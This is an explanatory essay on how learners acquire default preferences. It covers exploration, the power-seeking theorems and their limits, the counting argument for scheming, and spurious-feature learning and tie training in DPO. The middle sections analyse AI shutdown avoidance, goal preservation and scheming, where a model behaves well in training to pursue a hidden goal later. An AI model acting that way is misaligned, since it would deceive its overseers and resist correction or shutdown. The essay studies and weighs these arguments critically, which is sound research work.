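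*Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a related situation, in which a decision-maker accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Successive acceptances make the decision-maker's information more precise, while a rejection returns it to a baseline level, so what the decision-maker knows at any time depends on its earlier decisions.

### What exploration repairs and costs

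The usual remedy is to make the learner try options that it currently rates as worse. In the example with payoffs of 0.4 and 0.5, the greedy learner loses 0.1 per round in the 75 per cent of cases where it gets stuck, or 0.075 on average. If it instead took the option with the lower average in one round out of 20, its estimate of the risky option would approach 0.5. It would then lose 0.1 only in the exploratory rounds, or 0.005 per round on average. It could reduce this loss further by exploring less and less often, as long as it never stopped completely.

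The bank could similarly approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If 30 out of 100 defaulted, it could estimate that about 10 per cent of all applicants would default, but it would have made 30 bad loans. A court could learn from random releases in the same way, but other people might be harmed.

In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, the seller's losses without exploration after 500 customers were about 27 times the ideal profit from one customer, and they kept growing. When the seller charged 0.5 whenever its belief came within 0.3 of the point where learning stops, its losses after 2,000 customers were 4.1 times that profit. Charging 1 instead, a price at which both formulas predict the same sales, led to losses of 144. Harrison and colleagues could avoid this price because they assumed only two possible formulas and knew where the two crossed.

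Exploration can also help an agent with a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which a learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. A learner that gives an unknown option a 7 per cent chance of being good would try it about 7 per cent of the time instead of never. But if AIXI's prediction of permanent punishment were correct, it would lose all future reward after a single exploratory action, and it has no safer way to test the prediction.

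Slivkins and colleagues list several practical problems with exploration. It may give a current user a worse result mainly for the benefit of later users, and it makes systems more complicated to build. Sometimes users make the choices themselves, and an online platform can't force them to try new products. Some large-scale experiments confirm the need for exploration, while in others the greedy method performed well without it.

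## Why can most goals favour the same action?

The learners in the previous section each had a fixed goal, and their preferences came from what they could find out. An environment can also favour an action before anyone specifies a goal, because some actions suit more goals than others.

### Three rooms

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to room A, which it can never leave. Going right leads to a junction where it can choose room B or room C, and it can never leave those either. Each room has a reward, and the agent wants to end up in the room with the highest one. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each room is equally likely to be the best. The agent should go left only if A is the best room, so going right is the better choice with probability two thirds.

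The same count works without random draws. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can go to the three rooms in six ways. Two put the 10 in room A, and the other four favour going right. This is another many-to-one map, this time from goals to actions.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this argument to *Markov decision processes*. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. A *policy* specifies an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value of

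R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent visits, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. If γ is 0, the agent in the example compares only room A with the junction, and neither has an advantage. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

The main theorem concerns this patient agent. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome is the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. Suppose also that the first set contains a copy of the second, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first. Then for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. A permutation rearranges the same rewards among the states, as in the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0.

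The proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right. Whenever left is strictly better, room A has the highest reward, so swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better. Different reward functions get different partners, so left can never be better for a majority of reward functions. Swapping the rewards of A and C gives each function that favours left a second partner, which is why the ratio in the example is two to one.

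Shutdown fits the theorem because it is usually modelled as a state that the agent can never leave, so it provides only one long-run outcome. If the agent can remain in any of several other states, each of them can swap places with shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in a position where going left means immediate death, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other final screens. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

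The word "power" in the title has a formal definition. It is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s. The formula subtracts the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 1/2, the mean of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws.

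Going right therefore leads to more power and is also optimal more often, but an action can be optimal more often even if it leads to less power. Suppose there are four rooms in a row, the last of which is shutdown, and the agent can stay in a room forever or move to the next, but can't go back. A patient agent has a power of 4/5 in the first room and only 3/4 in the second. Yet moving on is optimal in three quarters of draws, because the best room is probably further along. The theorem doesn't apply here because the agent can also reach the later outcomes by staying in the first room for now and moving later. Still, shutdown is the best room to end up in for only one draw in four. In a similar example from Turner and colleagues, the action that leads to more power is optimal in only a third of draws.

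### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the argument still applies to them, because it depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choice. The table applies four decision rules to the three rooms.

| Decision rule | How often it leads right, over the six arrangements |
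|---|---|
| Choose the room with the highest reward | In four of the six |
| Choose the room with the lowest reward | In four of the six |
| Choose a room at random | With probability 2/3 in each |
| Always choose room A | Never |

Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, for every parameter setting that favours the first set, n permutations of it favour the second. The permuted settings must all be different, even when they come from different starting settings. Within each family of permutations, at least n times as many settings then favour the second set as the first. In the example, n is 2 for the rules that use rewards. The rule that always chooses A is not retargetable and does not show the tendency.

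Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player starts in a room full of traps. Suppose the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more of the possible screens show places outside the first room than inside it, so a planner that could reach any of them would leave the room under most permutations of any reward function. But DQN, an early algorithm for learning from reward with a neural network, explores too poorly to leave the room, so changing the reward cannot redirect it to the screens outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for better exploration, can reach them.

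The domain supplies the larger set of outcomes, but these can influence a learner's behaviour only if the learner can reach them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to be stronger in better algorithms, whereas an ordinary prior has less influence as a learner gets more informative data. However, their analysis of the game is mostly mathematical, and they did not measure the effect by training agents with many different rewards.

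### When swapping rewards does not work

Having more outcomes isn't enough if the agent can't choose among them reliably. Suppose the doors beyond the junction work only 70 per cent of the time, so an agent that tries to enter B ends up in C with probability 0.3, and vice versa. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0 and A has the 9, going left guarantees 9, while going right gives at most 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. Left is also better if A has the 10, so four of the six arrangements favour left.

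The theorem's result is supposed to hold for every reward function, but it fails for this one. With uniform random rewards, going right is still better in about 57 per cent of draws, so the tendency to favour it is weaker but still present. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the required symmetry hard to satisfy. Pac-Man would be a harder case if the ghosts moved at random, since no policy could then guarantee a particular final screen.

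A second problem is that people usually reward features, such as points or distance travelled, rather than choosing a separate reward for every state. Suppose rooms A, B and C contain zero, one and two coins, and the reward is some number w times the number of coins. With w = 5, the rewards are 0, 5 and 10. No value of w produces the other five arrangements of these numbers. The agent goes right if w is positive and left if w is negative, and we can't predict which the designers will choose by counting the six arrangements.

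Features can also strengthen the tilt. Suppose each side leads to two rooms, so neither has an advantage when every room has its own reward. Now suppose the reward depends only on lamp colour, and both rooms on the left have red lamps while the rooms on the right have a green and a blue one. Two of the three colours are on the right, so two thirds of reward draws favour going right. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers restricted sets of reward functions like this, but only if every swapped reward function is also in the set.

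The result depends even more on whether goals can be about actions. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and pressing the left button at the first step shuts it down. Its later presses then have no effect, but are still recorded. Of the possible records, 2⁹ = 512 begin with each button, so if every record gets its own random reward, neither first press has an advantage. If rewards depend only on what the agent observes, the 512 records with shutdown count as one outcome. If the other 512 all lead to different observations, there are 513 outcomes, and shutdown is best in only one of every 513 random draws of the rewards, on average.

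One can object that counting the actions of a switched-off machine is artificial. That objection is a reason to prefer one description of goals over another, but it does not follow from the theorem.

### How much follows for realistic choices?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He randomly chooses how much Sia values each complete way the world could be, independently of the others. The values all have the same mean, and each is as likely to lie above it as below it by any given amount.

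In a single choice between two acts, this gives Sia no bias, because each act is equally likely to be the better one, whatever it involves. With three or more acts and normally distributed values, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An act's expected value is an average over the worlds it might bring about, and averaging pulls it towards the middle. The spread of the expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. An act with a wider spread is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best.

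Sia shows two further biases when it makes a series of choices. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, it will wait in four fifths of cases, since today's prize is the best only one time in five. Sia also tends to keep its desires. In Gallow's example, changing them leads to one fixed result, while keeping them leaves a choice between two. If the values of the three resulting worlds come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3, as in the example of the three rooms. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the stronger claim that instrumental rationality *requires* an agent to preserve its goals, but leaves open how often random goals would favour doing so.

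Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive improvement. The bias towards having more choices also isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of Sia's possible plans begin with playing, so an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play at least once.

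Pac-Man avoids this complication because death prevents all the other outcomes and survival is certain for at least the next step. Whether a real decision resembles Pac-Man or Russian roulette depends on details that the count of goals does not include.

These details include what an agent must give up or risk to pursue something. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because the attempt takes time and may fail. Similarly, an agent may benefit from more power but have no good reason to pursue it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

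Even a real bias may be small. An act can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be very unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but any particular round number is still very unlikely to be picked. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. Gallow asks critics who reject the use of random desires which probability distribution they would use instead.

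### From possible goals to trained ones

The theorem counts all permutations of a reward function equally. Turner and colleagues note that designers may be much more likely to specify some permutations than others, since they try to choose good rewards. If designers deliberately give room A a reward of 0.9, while B and C still get uniform draws between 0 and 1, going right is best in only 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of cases. Four of the six permutations of every such reward function still favour going right, but the designers don't choose among them at random. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

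The trained agent's goal can also differ from the reward function. Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's later argument that training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximise reward. Reward determines how the training algorithm changes the network, and the changed network may pursue something else in new situations. In the maze experiments described earlier, agents trained with the same reward chose different objects. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, which would make training retargetable, but they call this speculation.

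*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, lists a power-seeking theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) that deals more directly with trained agents. It considers all the goals that fit the rewards seen in training and assumes that the agent learns one of them at random. In the example of the three rooms, suppose training establishes that B is worth 0.6 and C less, but the agent never visits A. If its value for A is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it will go right with probability 0.6. More training in B and C won't change this, because it leaves A's value undetermined.

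This is closer to a default that survives more data, because the domain doesn't settle the question. But the uniform draw is an assumption about the learner. A network might instead value A according to how much it resembles B, and then the probability could take any value.

### Counting deceptive goals

A related dispute is about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report discusses a counting argument for expecting scheming. A great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific goal. Schemers would therefore make up the majority of possible models that score well.

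Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot generalise, because most functions that fit the training data fail on new cases. The earlier example of networks with 128 possible inputs illustrates their point. When the true function was simple, the trained networks did much better on new cases than a function picked at random from those that fit the training data would have.

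A defender of the argument can reply that functions or goals should not all count equally. If training favours simple goals, for instance, each could have a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its description in bits. Suppose there are a million scheming goals for every honest one. If each scheming goal takes 20 more bits to describe, the two groups have about equal weight, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If it takes 30 more bits, the odds are about a thousand to one against scheming. If both kinds take the same number of bits, the odds are a million to one in favour. The number of goals is the same in all three cases, so the disagreement is about the weights.

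Carlsmith gives more credence to a looser version of the argument: many kinds of goal could lead to scheming, and nobody knows exactly how training selects among them, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. This is a reasonable argument for taking scheming seriously, but it doesn't provide a particular probability because, as with Bertrand's chords, not knowing which possibility is true doesn't determine how to spread probability over them.

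For RNA, mutation supplies a measure that researchers can check against natural molecules. The corresponding process for trained systems is training. Researchers could in principle repeat it many times and count the resulting goals to replace the assumed weights with measured ones. But a schemer and an honest model may behave identically throughout training, so researchers would need another way to tell which goal each run had produced.

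## What does a model trained on comparisons learn when good answers share irrelevant features?

Developers who can't write down a reward function can train a model on comparisons instead. People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

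Preferred answers may share features that do not make them better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) lists several biases that earlier studies found in models trained on comparisons. Singhal and colleagues reported a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, Sharma and colleagues reported a tendency to agree with the user, and Zhang and colleagues reported a preference for numbered lists and other formatting. The paper calls such features *spurious* and features that determine an answer's quality *causal*. Its theory describes how training gives weight to spurious features and why more comparisons of the same kind do not necessarily remove that weight.

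### Where the weight comes from

The theory covers a *log-linear policy*, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features and gives it a probability proportional to e raised to that score. For each pair, let Δφ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let θ be the change in the weights since the start of training. The DPO loss for the pair is

−ln σ(β θ·Δφ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

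The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of Δφ with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(β θ·Δφ), so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin pushes less. For small margins, 1 − σ(z) is approximately 1/2 − z/4. Training settles where the pushes average to zero, which gives

θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ.

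Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is its *second-moment matrix*, which holds the average product of each pair of entries. Fitting every preferred answer's lead to 2/β by least squares gives the same weights.

Suppose answers differ in one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length, and that β and the mean squared difference in each feature are all 1. Preferred answers are more accurate by 0.4 on average and longer by 0.3, and the average product of the two differences is 0.5. The formula gives a weight of 0.67 to accuracy and 0.27 to length.

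Moya and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can learn to give weight to length: *mean bias*, where preferred answers are longer on average, and *leakage*, where differences in length correlate with differences in accuracy. The table shows the effect of each in the example.

| Training data | Mean length difference | Average product | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
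| Mean bias alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Leakage alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Both, with a smaller mean bias | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |

Leakage alone gives length a negative weight. More accurate answers tend to be longer in these data, so we would expect preferred answers to be longer. If they are not, the best fit penalizes length. The two channels therefore partly cancel when both are present, or cancel completely when the mean length difference is 0.2.

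A larger sample from the same source only brings the learned weights closer to 0.67 and 0.27, because these values depend on μ and Σ, which describe the source and not the sample. The comparisons determine the weight on length, whereas they would leave an unidentified quantity open. More comparisons therefore make the learner more certain of that weight.

Giving weight to length does no harm as long as length keeps the same relation to preference. In the example, the preferred answer's average lead is 0.67 × 0.4 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.35. If better answers were 0.3 shorter after deployment instead of 0.3 longer, the lead would drop to 0.19. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n training pairs, and a shift error, which does not depend on n.

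### When labels depend only on quality

The theorem says that if there is mean bias or leakage, the spurious weight is "generically" not zero. The exception is the case in which the two channels cancel:

μ_s = Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c.

The subscripts c and s denote the causal and spurious parts, so in the example the right side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The appendix excludes this exception because it has measure zero: values of μ and Σ drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never satisfy it.

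But μ depends on Σ through the way annotators judge. Suppose they follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard model of comparisons, and judge by accuracy alone. If answer A is more accurate than answer B by x, they prefer A with probability σ(wx), which is approximately 1/2 + wx/4 when x is small. Averaging over pairs gives μ_c = (w/2)Σ_cc and μ_s = (w/2)Σ_sc, which satisfy the equation exactly. With w = 0.8, preferred answers are on average more accurate by 0.4 and longer by 0.2, and training recovers a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and none on length. With unlimited data, training recovers these weights outside the linear regime too, because the model can learn the annotators' rule.

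So the exception includes what may be the most natural case, in which annotators judge by quality and the model has access to everything they judge by. Moya and colleagues even assume that changing only the spurious features would leave people's preferences unchanged. In the linear regime, the labels don't need to follow Bradley–Terry. The model gives length no weight if the labels depend only on accuracy and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in accuracy.

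A spurious feature gets weight when it helps predict the labels even after the model has accounted for the causal features. In the example, 0.2 of the mean length difference follows from the link between length and accuracy. The remaining 0.1 must have another cause, such as annotators who like long answers, and this remainder produces the whole weight of 0.27.

The paper's experiments supply such an explanation in different ways:

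- In the main linear experiments, the simulated annotators' choices depend on the spurious features as well as the causal ones.
- In a test of how ties affect the causal weights, the experimenters set μ directly and gave the spurious features a mean difference of their own.
- In the neural-network experiments, each of ten causal features measures quality with an error as large as the spread of quality itself. One spurious feature tracks quality almost without error, so it predicts the labels better than all ten causal features together.
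- In a small test of reward learning, one causal feature and the spurious one always change together. The data fix only the sum of their two weights, and the theorem does not strictly apply because Σ has no inverse.

Two of the linear experiments used labels based only on causal features. In one, the spurious weights rose early in training and then slowly fell, but were still above the formula's prediction when training stopped after 15,000 steps. With unlimited pairs and enough steps, these weights should have reached zero.

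The other experiment tested up to 50,000 pairs and reversed the sign of the spurious features after training. Accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below 50 per cent. The experimenters capped the overall size of the weights, which can make a model spread its limited weight over everything that predicts the label, including spurious features that the labels do not depend on. But if both kinds of feature had the same scale, accuracy on the reversed pairs would still be above 50 per cent with the cap and the listed correlation of 0.75, so the cap alone does not seem to explain the result.

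The theory is still relevant to real comparisons. Annotators may well like long answers for their own sake, and a model may measure an answer's length much more easily than its accuracy. But the persistent error then comes from biased labels or poorly measured quality, and a correlation between quality and length is not enough to cause it.

The effect can be large when a shortcut predicts quality better than the causal features do. The neural networks trained on ordinary comparisons ranked only about 25 per cent of pairs correctly when the spurious correlation was reversed, and their accuracy hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

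### Training on pairs of equal quality

The proposed remedy is *tie training*. Developers add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and randomly label one answer in each pair as "preferred". The DPO loss stays the same.

Suppose that the model gives one answer in a tie a lead of m (with β included). Averaged over the two possible labels, its loss is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)].

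The average loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2. Scoring one answer higher raises the loss more when the label disagrees than it lowers the loss when the label agrees, so training pushes m towards zero. If the two answers differ only in length, training can reduce m only by reducing the weight on length.

In the formula, random labels make the ties' average difference zero, so ties add nothing to μ, but they do add to the spurious part of Σ. Suppose developers add as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, and the ties have a mean squared length difference of 4. The weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.04, and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.78, close to the 0.80 it would have if length were not an input. If better answers became shorter by 0.3, the preferred answer's average lead would now fall only from 0.32 to 0.30.

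Moya and colleagues also give a limit on how much weight can remain. If α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ₀ and s² are the mean squared spurious differences in ordinary pairs and ties, the remaining fraction is at most

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)s²).

For the example, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2, and the actual fraction is 0.16. With several spurious features, the result needs an extra assumption, because a badly designed set of ties could strengthen the model's preference for some of them.

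When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the neural networks' accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25 to 70 per cent. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets, because estimation error obscured it in smaller ones.

In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined the better choice. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated with it in training at a strength of 0.99. The labels always favoured the better hotel, so the relevant details were enough to find the right answer. But a model could do nearly as well by reading one irrelevant number instead of weighing price against distance.

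The experimenters trained the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30 per cent of the enlarged set. "Informative" ties gave one hotel the best irrelevant details and the other the worst. In the weaker ties, the irrelevant details still matched the small remaining difference in quality between the hotels. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
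|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With weaker ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The two kinds of tie involved the same amount of extra data, so the 10-point difference between them in the last column must come from how the experimenters built the ties. In a separate test, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11.4 points when 10 per cent of the pairs were ties, and by 22.3 points when 50 per cent were. The experimenters did not vary the number of ordinary pairs, so the result shows that ties help this model, but not whether more ordinary comparisons would also have helped.

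### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a single tie would change a trained model's reliance on spurious features. The tie's effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is how much higher the model scores one of the tied answers than the other. A tie with m = 0 has no effect because the model already scores both answers equally. The effect is about 7.6 times as strong at m = 2 as at m = 0.2.

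Whether a tie helps also depends on the direction in which it pushes the weights. When a tie changes the spurious weights, the ordinary pairs shift the other weights in response, and the combined effect can increase the model's reliance on spurious features. In simulations with log-linear models, the calculation correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8 per cent of ties, including every tie it predicted would do harm.

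This calculation requires knowing the spurious features and how the training loss curves around the solution. A simpler method ranks ties by the size of m alone, which developers can get by running the model on both answers. If spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape in the ties as in the training data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). The tie with a lead of 2 then has about 76 times the expected benefit of the one with a lead of 0.2.

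Moya, Matlia and colleagues compared this method with picking ties at random. In the log-linear models, 100 selected ties did as well as about 300 random ones. In neural networks, 500 selected ties did better than 1,500 random ones. In a new version of the hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1 per cent with 500 selected ties and 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones.

The advantage was smaller in a task built from real safety comparisons. The experimenters always labelled the safe answer as preferred, and inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more than the other answer in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4 per cent with 500 selected ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones.

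### When all the winners come from one source

Developers often build comparisons from two sources. For instance, an expert or a stronger model writes all the preferred answers, and the model being trained writes all the rejected ones. Any consistent difference between the two sources then becomes a mean bias.

For an extreme case of this distortion, suppose that preferred answers are still better by 0.4 on average, but that each one also differs from its rejected partner by exactly 1 on some feature of style. The formula then gives style a weight of 2 and quality a weight of 0, because style alone separates every preferred answer from its rejected partner. More pairs from the same two generators would not change these weights.

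Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, met a milder form of this problem when teaching new facts to a language model. They first trained the model on synthetic texts that contained the facts, then built comparisons with a reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so ordinary DPO would make the model less likely to give correct answers just because it had phrased them differently from the reference.

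The method uses another language model as a judge to find pairs in which the model's own rejected answer is correct, then reverses the labels so that this answer becomes the preferred one. If a share p of the rejected answers is wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With 100 wrong answers and 200 correct ones, the weight is 1/2, so the 100 ordinary pairs together push towards the reference style as strongly as the 200 reversed pairs push against it. This assumes that style differs by the same amount in every pair.

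On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, the new method improved accuracy with these reference answers, but ordinary DPO did not. On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, the new method reached 98.2 per cent overall accuracy, and the model could give the old or the new fact depending on the period asked about.

Yamamoto and Kawahara make clear that the style pushes cancel only at the start of training. Suppose the ordinary pairs differ by 1 in factual accuracy and by 1 in style, while the reversed pairs differ only in style. The formula of Moya and colleagues then gives a final weight of 4 on accuracy and −2 on style, so the model would prefer its own style to the reference style. If the same style-only pairs had random labels, as in tie training, the weights would be 2 and 0. These margins are too large for the formula to be accurate, but the exact loss on the reversed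 pairs also keeps falling as the style weight becomes more negative. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit training to keep the model close to its starting point.

### How many answers to offer

The format of the question can also distort a learned reward. Some developers ask people to pick the best of several answers instead of two. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry gives each answer i a reward r_i and assumes that people choose it with probability e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^(r_j) over all the answers. The ratio of two answers' probabilities then doesn't depend on which other answers are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Xu, Dong and colleagues argued in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) that this assumption can lead training to reward answers that people do not prefer.

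Suppose 60 per cent of people want a short answer, 40 per cent want a long one, and none of them care which answer of the right length they get. A language model writes short answers 80 per cent of the time. Developers collect a very large number of choices and fit one reward for short answers and another for long ones.

| Answers per question | Reward for short minus reward for long |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 |
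| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.50 |

With two answers, only the questions that offer one short and one long answer are informative. People choose the short answer 60 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in its favour. With five answers, most of the informative questions offer four short answers and one long one. The people who want a short answer divide their choices among the four, so each gets 15 per cent, while the long answer gets 40 per cent. This raises the fitted reward for long answers relative to short ones.

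The people and the language model are the same in all three rows, and more questions in the same format would only make each estimate more precise. Asking people to compare two answers at a time would avoid the problem here. Developers could also keep the longer lists and fit a choice model that accounts for similar answers being substitutes.

### Who can certify a tie?

Tie training can have an advantage because it requires people to recognise equal quality instead of listing every spurious feature. Annotators could mark two answers as about equally good without saying how they differ, and training on such pairs would reduce the weight on any spurious features that differ between them.

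But somebody has to judge which features are irrelevant. In the hotel experiments, the experimenters knew that street numbers did not matter because they had written the rule for quality. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hidden in real data, and that developers must estimate it from noisy human feedback or imperfect reward models.

Small random differences in quality between tied answers do little damage to tie training. In simulations where these differences had a variance of 0.1 and the spurious differences had a variance of 5, tie training still reduced the spurious weights about as much as the theory predicted. However, the simulated quality differences were independent of the spurious features.

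A judge who likes long answers makes a different kind of error. Suppose the judge treats one unit of length as worth b units of accuracy. When this judge calls two answers of different lengths equal, the longer one is less accurate. Training on the pair pushes the model to score the two answers equally, which moves the weight it gives length relative to accuracy towards b.

In the running example, the model starts with a weight of 0.27 on length and 0.67 on accuracy, a ratio of 0.4. Adding as many ties as before gives these results:

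| Value the judge gives to length (b) | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

A judge less biased than the model still helps, though much less than an unbiased one, while a judge more biased than the model makes it worse. Asking more people would not correct a bias they share, but a slower, more careful check might.

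Selecting ties by the model's own margin could make such errors more harmful. It picks the pairs that the model scores as most unequal, and some of these may really be unequal but wrongly labeled as ties by the judge. Moya, Matlia and colleagues avoided this problem by making each tie from a single answer and changing only details they knew to be irrelevant. They leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data.

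Certification is easier when there is something to check the answers against. The judge in Yamamoto and Kawahara's method compares each answer with a reference answer or the source document, but it certifies only that two answers agree on the facts. A user may reasonably prefer the shorter or clearer one, and a model trained to treat them as equal would lose that preference along with preferences for irrelevant features.

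## Which tests separate a domain's default from something learned?

A reward model may favour long answers because annotators liked them, because a network can measure length more easily than accuracy, or because the model already favoured them before it was trained on any comparisons. Its scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the preference changes too.

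| Change | If the preference stays, it does not depend on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Train different learners in the same domain | Anything on which the learners differ | Whether it comes from the domain or from something the learners share |
| Train the same learner in a different domain | Whatever changed in the domain | Whether it comes from the learner or from what the domains share |
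| Train on increasing amounts of data | The amount of data, within the range tested | Whether the data teach the preference or leave the question open |
| Shuffle the training labels | Which label goes with which input | Whether it comes from the inputs, from how common each label is, or from the learner |
| Remove the informative part of the question | The removed information | Whether the learner started with it or learned it |
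| Reorder or rename the options | Their positions or names | Why the learner favours that content |

### Different learners, similar order

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared when ten language models learned 91 small tasks. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The tasks included copying a word, putting it in capitals and translating it, and some combined simpler tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers tested about 20 copies of each model saved during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They noted when the model first got 80 per cent of the answers right on each task.

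They compared the models' orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's positions in the two orders. Identical orders give a correlation of 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except for two adjacent tasks that are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

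Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlations between learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Every model learned to copy early, and translation came later than changing the form of a word. The models had learned from different mixtures of text. For example, Crystal's emphasised code and Amber's ordinary language, yet their learning orders correlated at 0.87.

This agreement suggests that the order comes from the tasks, perhaps because some tasks depend on others. For example, a model that can't form "running" can hardly produce "RUNNING". But dependence can't fully explain the order, because in 22 of 76 cases a combined task came before at least one of its parts, and in three of these it came before both.

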